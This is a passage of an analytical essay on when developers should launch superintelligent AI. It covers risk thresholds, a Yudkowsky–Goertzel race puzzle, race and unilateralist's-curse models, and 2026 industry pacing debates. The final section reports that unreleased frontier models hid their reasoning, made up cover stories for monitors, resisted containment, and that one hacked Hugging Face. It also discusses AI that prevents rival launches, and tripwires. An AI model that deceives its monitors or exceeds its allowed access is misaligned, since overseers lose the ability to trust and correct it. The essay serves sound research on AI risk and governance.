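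One of Bostrom's supporters argued that the opposite approach is worse because, if every potential person counts, the billions now alive become negligible beside the 10²³ or more who might exist. The supporter also doubted that most people care strongly about the distant future, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not see extinction as uniquely bad. This is a fair objection to the last row of the table above. But a person who would give up a tenth of a very long life for future generations isn't treating anyone alive as negligible.

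Häggström's other main complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. In an earlier paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), Häggström imagined a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers. Häggström accepts that giving everyone on Earth a veto would block almost any large project, but he wants a solid majority to agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. When Kulveit complained that the surgery comparison ignores the patient's wishes, Bostrom replied that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform a decision whoever makes it. That is true, but such an analysis doesn't show whether a developer is entitled to decide for everyone else.

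Häggström also warned against applying an acceptable level of risk to each launch separately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had said he would accept up to a 2 percent chance that continuing to develop AI would cause extinction. If each new model carried a 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 launches.

Some readers objected that Bostrom assumes everyone gets the longer life, when perhaps only the rich would. If a tenth of people gained 1,400 years and the rest gained nothing, the limit on acceptable risk in the simplest calculation would fall from 97 to 77 percent, and any risk would leave the other nine-tenths worse off.

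Bostrom calculated how extending lives without superintelligence would change the best pause, but another reader complained that he never estimated the chance of this happening. If lives were extended, the best pause would grow only from 3.6 to 4.9 months in the scenario with a 5 percent starting risk, but from 1.3 to 6.3 years with a 50 percent risk. Bostrom said that progress in longevity medicine had been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

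### Outcomes between success and catastrophe

All these models treat each launch as either a success or a catastrophe, but a nearly Friendly AI might produce a future that is partly good, or one worse than extinction.

Bostrom suggests in a footnote that the risk of catastrophe can be read as the expected share of people who die, which allows for one kind of partial outcome. If 32 percent of humanity were sure to die, that would then affect average life expectancy as much as a 32 percent chance of everyone dying. The two would have very different effects on humanity's future, though, because the survivors of a partial disaster could rebuild.

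To include other outcomes, let a failed launch be worth k, where success is worth 1 and extinction 0. If a year's delay costs a share c of the value, the developer should launch when the risk of failure falls to:

c ÷ [(c + r) × (1 − k)]

Suppose delay costs 2.5 percent a year and safety work removes 10 percent of the risk a year:

| Value of a failed launch | Risk of failure at which to launch |
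|---|---|
| Half as good as success | 38% |
| As bad as extinction | 19% |
| As bad as success is good | 10% |
| 1,000 times as bad as success is good | 0.02% |

If the risk of failure is 5 percent, the developer should launch immediately in the first three cases but keep refining for decades in the fourth. The worst outcomes can therefore matter far more than the total chance of failure.

The decision to launch also depends on whether people could improve a partly good future later. Suppose a design is certain to achieve 95 percent of the attainable value, and the developer needs two more years to perfect it. If launching makes the shortfall permanent, finishing first gains 5 percent but loses about 5 percent through delay, so the choice is nearly even. If the AI would accept correction, the developer can launch now and finish the work afterwards, losing only 5 percent of the value of those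 two years.

Yudkowsky's decision is easier than most of these because he needs little time. At 2.5 percent a year, a month's delay loses about 0.2 percent of the value. On the graded view, his design is worth 95 now, 97 in a month and 100 in two, so he should wait two months. If safety has a margin of four points, he should launch after one month. With a margin of one point, or on the near-miss view, he should wait two. If he doesn't know which view is right, waiting two months leaves him at most about 0.2 points worse off than the best choice. If his design is the near miss that scored −40, launching now could leave him 140 points worse off.

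## How a less careful rival changes the choice

If no rival is close, Yudkowsky should usually take both months to finish his design. Goertzel changes this because his 80 percent design may determine the future before the perfect one is ready. People will also die during the delay, but two months of deaths reduce the value by less than half a percent, so the calculations below omit them.

### The puzzle under each view

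The percentages here measure how close a design is to a Friendly one, and the first launch is final.

On the graded view, Yudkowsky should launch first if Goertzel is certain to launch in a month. That secures 95 percent of the attainable value, while holding out for the perfect design leaves the world with the 80 percent that Goertzel's AI would secure. Yudkowsky could try to launch the 97 percent version just before Goertzel is ready, but he would gain only two points if he succeeded and lose 15 if Goertzel launched first, so he would have to be about 88 percent sure of success to justify waiting.

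Few rivals keep to an exact schedule. Suppose instead that Goertzel has a chance h of launching in any given month. Yudkowsky gets to launch a perfect design only if Goertzel fails to launch in both months, so waiting is worth on average:

0.8 + 0.2 × (1 − h)²

This is more than 0.95 when h is below about 13 percent. The limit applies to all his rivals together. If ten independent rivals each have a 5 percent chance of launching in a given month, the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent. The arithmetic, and so the answer, is the same if "95 percent" means the odds that a launch turns out well.

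On the threshold view with a margin of one point, a 95 percent design is worth no more than Goertzel's design, so Yudkowsky gains nothing by launching it. Waiting gives him a (1 − h)² chance of a perfect launch, so waiting is better unless Goertzel is certain to launch first. With a margin of four points, Yudkowsky should still launch after one month.

The near-miss view has the strangest implications. With the invented figures from the launch puzzle, Yudkowsky's present design is worth −40 and Goertzel's is worth 0, so Yudkowsky should let Goertzel win rather than launch now. He also shouldn't give in to fear and launch after a month, when his design would be worth −60.

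Yudkowsky may not know which view is right. Suppose he is torn between the graded view and the threshold view with a one-point margin, and h is 50 percent. If the graded view is right, waiting is worth 0.85 and launching 0.95. If the threshold view is right, waiting is worth 0.25 and launching nothing. Waiting therefore wins if he gives the threshold view more than about 29 percent credence. The same calculation for other values of h gives:

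| Goertzel's chance of launching each month | Credence in the threshold view above which waiting wins |
|---|---|
| 10% | Waiting always wins |
| 20% | 3% |
| 30% | 10% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 70% | 59% |
| 90% | 94% |

If the rival is slow, even a slight suspicion that the threshold view is right is enough reason for Yudkowsky to wait, but if the rival is fast, he would have to be nearly sure of it, because he would rarely finish first.

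If Goertzel is certain to launch in a month, the threshold view no longer affects the decision, because on that view everything is lost whatever Yudkowsky does. Going ahead would gain 15 points if the graded view is right and lose 40 if the near-miss view is right. Yudkowsky should therefore stay out if he thinks the near-miss view is more than three-eighths as likely as the graded one.

### "Only probably kill us"

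Yudkowsky had argued with other researchers about a similar choice four years before the commenter posed the puzzle. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he described realising that the AI he had once planned to build would have killed everyone, including him. He had developed careful arguments for going ahead at full speed, but he came to see that even the best project in the world could end in disaster. He thought AI researchers could easily imagine a rival beating them, but the possibility of their own mistake killing six billion people seemed less real to them.

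Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in the comments. He understood Yudkowsky's plan as solving Friendliness first and then building a powerful AI, and he expected somebody else to build one while Yudkowsky was still working on Friendliness. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that there is no point in arriving sooner unless you know your plan leads somewhere good.

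Legg thought it might not be hard to build a safer machine than the competition would, since most of the AI researchers he had talked to said worrying about safety was nuts. If somebody was going to switch on a superintelligence, he preferred "a machine that will only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would.

Yudkowsky answered that the problem is pass-fail and "you're not being graded on a curve", so a project that doesn't have enough time to solve it still fails. He advised researchers not to think about their rivals or how much time they had left. In theory a person could pay attention to both the rivals and the problem, but he thought nobody manages it in practice.

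Nesov was more willing to bargain. He agreed that if disaster is otherwise 99.9 percent certain, people should use a plan that they know has a 1 percent chance of success. That is Legg's rule, and the two disagreed only about whether a hurried safety effort could get anywhere near 1 percent. Nesov compared such an effort to guessing a 150-bit key when you have only the first 100 bits, which gives you a chance of about one in a quadrillion. Finding ten more bits at the last minute makes you a thousand times likelier to guess correctly, but the chance is still only about one in a trillion.

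By this rule, Yudkowsky should launch his design if it really has a 95 percent chance of success, Goertzel's really has an 80 percent chance, and Goertzel is certain to launch. But Yudkowsky doubted that anyone who hadn't solved the problem could know such odds.

In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, Kaj Sotala and a co-author said they would rather have a 40 percent chance of achieving 40 percent safety than a 10 percent chance of achieving complete safety. If these figures are right, the first strategy succeeds 16 percent of the time (40 percent of 40 percent) and the second 10 percent. Yudkowsky replied that he had seen many ideas whose inventors thought they had a 40 percent chance of working, but that he knew had no chance.

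His reason was that an AI may rewrite itself a billion times. If each rewrite had an independent one-in-a-hundred-million chance of corrupting its goals, the goals would survive all of them only about once in 22,000 attempts. Someone satisfied with a rough 40 percent would never think the problem through enough to notice this.

Sotala's strategy is the worse one if its stopgap measures truly have less than a 25 percent chance of being safe. The proposal anticipated Yudkowsky's confidence that they would fail, warning that people who feel 99 percent sure of something like this should usually treat it as 70 percent. That would leave a 30 percent chance of safety, which still puts the stopgap slightly ahead, by 12 percent to 10. The disagreement is therefore about how far to trust an expert's feeling that something cannot work.

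A commenter in the 2008 discussion suggested, as a compromise, working on Friendliness until the last moment when you are still confident of beating your competitors. Yudkowsky wasn't very worried about competitors. He thought anyone clever enough to build such an AI would probably also be clever enough to see the danger and slow down, and he called this "the last thread on which our doom now hangs". A reader answered that oil executives are clever too, that some people will take more risks with other people's lives, and that institutions can push even a well-meaning person to act against their own values. Events since then support the reader's view, because the heads of several leading AI companies now describe the dangers in public and continue to build.

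### When the rival reacts

In the puzzle, Goertzel's plans are fixed, but a real rival who heard that Yudkowsky had a design ready might skip his remaining tests and launch the same week.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of this kind of race. Each team has a random ability to build AI, between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

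Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how able any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting somebody else win, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

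s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for races in which each team knows its own ability, and for races in which everybody knows everybody's. With μ at 1, the chance of disaster is:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
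| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams makes the race safer in every case. Extra teams make these races more dangerous, but in the model they can make a race safer if ability matters enough and each team knows only its own ability. The winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks to catch up.

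Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. When every team can see the others' abilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a leader who is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2. With an enmity of 0.5, the same leader chooses 0.4. In this model, it is bad for both Yudkowsky and Goertzel that Yudkowsky knows exactly how close Goertzel is. Secrecy could reduce the danger, but it would also make it harder for the teams to trust each other enough to make a deal.

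In this heavily simplified model, every launch is either a success or a disaster, and every team knows how much risk it is running and accepts it in order to win. Real developers may instead launch a dangerous design because they think it is safe.

### The most optimistic developer decides

Several developers who all want the best for humanity can still launch too early. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take an action that affects everybody. Each member judges independently whether the action would do good, and their judgements contain random errors. If each member acts whenever they think it would do good, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group.

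Suppose a launch would do harm, with a true value of −1, and each developer's estimate is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer would wrongly think the launch worthwhile 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one developer makes this mistake is about 50 percent with four developers and 82 percent with ten, even if none of them is selfish or unusually careless.

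One remedy is for each developer to require more than a favourable estimate before launching. In an example where the launch is as likely to be good as bad, Bostrom and colleagues calculated that two developers should each launch only if their estimate is above 0.54. With four developers, the threshold is 1. Developers could also share their evidence or leave the decision to the group. But giving every developer a veto would produce the opposite mistake, because the most pessimistic one would decide.

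*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, points out that a fully rational developer would correct for the unilateralist's curse without being told to. The developer's choice matters only if nobody else would launch, and in that case everyone else must have seen a reason not to. In one of the post's examples, 15 people each have a 75 percent chance of judging an action correctly. If the action is harmful and they all follow their own impressions, somebody takes it 99 percent of the time. Rational people with a favourable impression would act only about 15 percent of the time, which by the post's formula cuts that chance to 43 percent. They would also miss 18 percent of good opportunities. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2 percent of the time.

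A vote works this well only if people's mistakes are independent, as one commenter noted. Developers who rely on similar tests may all overlook the same fault.

The curse is a particular problem for anyone who plans to launch early because a rival is careless. In the puzzle, an impartial narrator has scored both designs, but in reality Goertzel might score his own design at 95 and Yudkowsky's at 80. If both men followed the graded calculation and each thought the other had more than a 13 percent chance of launching in a month, both would try to launch immediately, although either would have preferred two months of work without the threat of a rival launch. One participant in the 2008 discussion said that the argument for taking fewer precautions because somebody else is more reckless is "not wrong", but that people err when they use it in a biased way.

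### Options the puzzle leaves out

Yudkowsky could offer to help Goertzel. In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Goertzel wrote that if a practical project such as his made the breakthrough, it would be very good to have people like Yudkowsky, who had thought deeply about the theory, to help guide the next steps. If the two of them could launch a 97 percent design together in a month, that would be better on the graded view than Yudkowsky launching alone today. On the near-miss view, helping Goertzel move from 80 to 97 percent would be a terrible mistake. It might also be impossible, since Yudkowsky didn't think Friendliness could be added to a finished AI.

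They could also agree to wait for the perfect design, which is the best outcome on every view. If both men accept the puzzle's figures and want what is best for humanity, neither has a reason to refuse unless he distrusts the other. On the graded view, if Goertzel might break the agreement without warning, Yudkowsky needs to be at least 75 percent sure that Goertzel will keep it. If Yudkowsky would see a breach coming in time to launch his own design first, he needs no trust, because his worst outcome is the 95 percent design he already has.

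Yudkowsky could also deploy his AI in a limited way, using it to help with the remaining work without giving it control over anything important. If that shortened the work from two months to one, waiting would be the better choice on the graded view whenever Goertzel's monthly chance of launching was below 25 percent, rather than below 13 percent. But the AI would have to be safe enough to work with, and its advice on its own values would be hard to check.

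Finally, Yudkowsky could launch a system that people can still correct. Suppose that h is 50 percent, and that the AI would stop Goertzel's launch and might then let Yudkowsky correct its remaining flaws. Launching now beats waiting if the chance of a successful correction is above 25 percent on the threshold view, or above 46 percent on the near-miss view. A moderate chance of correction can therefore reverse the advice to wait.

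An AI that can stop every rival from launching is already close to controlling the future, and people may not be able to take that control back. In the discussion of Sotala's proposal, one commenter recommended several independent layers of protection, such as tripwires that signal when an AI has done something it shouldn't. Another asked whether such layers would catch an AI with subtly wrong values that went on to achieve a tenth of the attainable good. Yudkowsky thought developers could use tripwires to learn when to abandon a design, but he considered it suicidal to use them to find a fault, patch it and announce that the AI was back on track.

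### The choice in 2026

AI companies now face several of these choices at once, without being told how good their designs are. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told her that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or made up a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

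Mills's sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't check the tests they describe. But if the sources are right, some of the people who know these models best think the models are on the wrong side of a threshold.

One proposal under discussion is to keep future frontier models inside the companies. Outsiders could still benefit from products the models had helped to make in science, mathematics and other fields. This would limit misuse by outsiders, but it would do little to prevent harm by the model itself. Mills notes that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Some employees of these companies still fear that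 executives will choose profits over safety.

A company that slows down alone can fall behind its close rivals. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research. In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed that the companies slow down together. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. He thought the same idea had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones.

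Under his three-step plan, each company would give outside evaluators employee-level access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind responded favourably on the day he published it.

Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they argue that antitrust law forbids rivals to agree to slow down, because slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They don't object to a company that decides on its own to slow down for safety. If they are right, a company may wait alone and risk being overtaken by a rival, but the agreement that would remove that risk is illegal.

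Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin the work, and President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Later that month, the White House published an accord of voluntary safety commitments. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Voluntary commitments do not remove the unilateralist's curse, because each company still judges for itself when its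 models are safe enough.

Some critics don't want the companies to set the pace even if they can agree on one. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. In the race model, the leader has more room to be careful than anyone else, which is one reason to welcome a proposal from it. But nothing in the model implies that the leader will choose a pace that suits the public.

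In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that a careful company should rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He wants Anthropic to set an example that its competitors feel pressure to follow, and he admits that staying ahead to do this also speeds up the whole field. In the terms of the puzzle, a careful developer who stays in front may be raising the chance that a rival launches soon. He still opposes a full stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, which is Legg's argument applied to governments instead of research teams.

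Working with the evaluators is the one step that Anthropic promised to take without waiting for anyone else, and it has since begun. Amodei now wants legislation to require evaluators across the industry, along with risk assessments, testing and speed limits on AI that improves itself. If every company had evaluators, companies might learn that a rival was breaking an agreement while they could still respond. They would then not need to trust one another nearly as much in order to wait.
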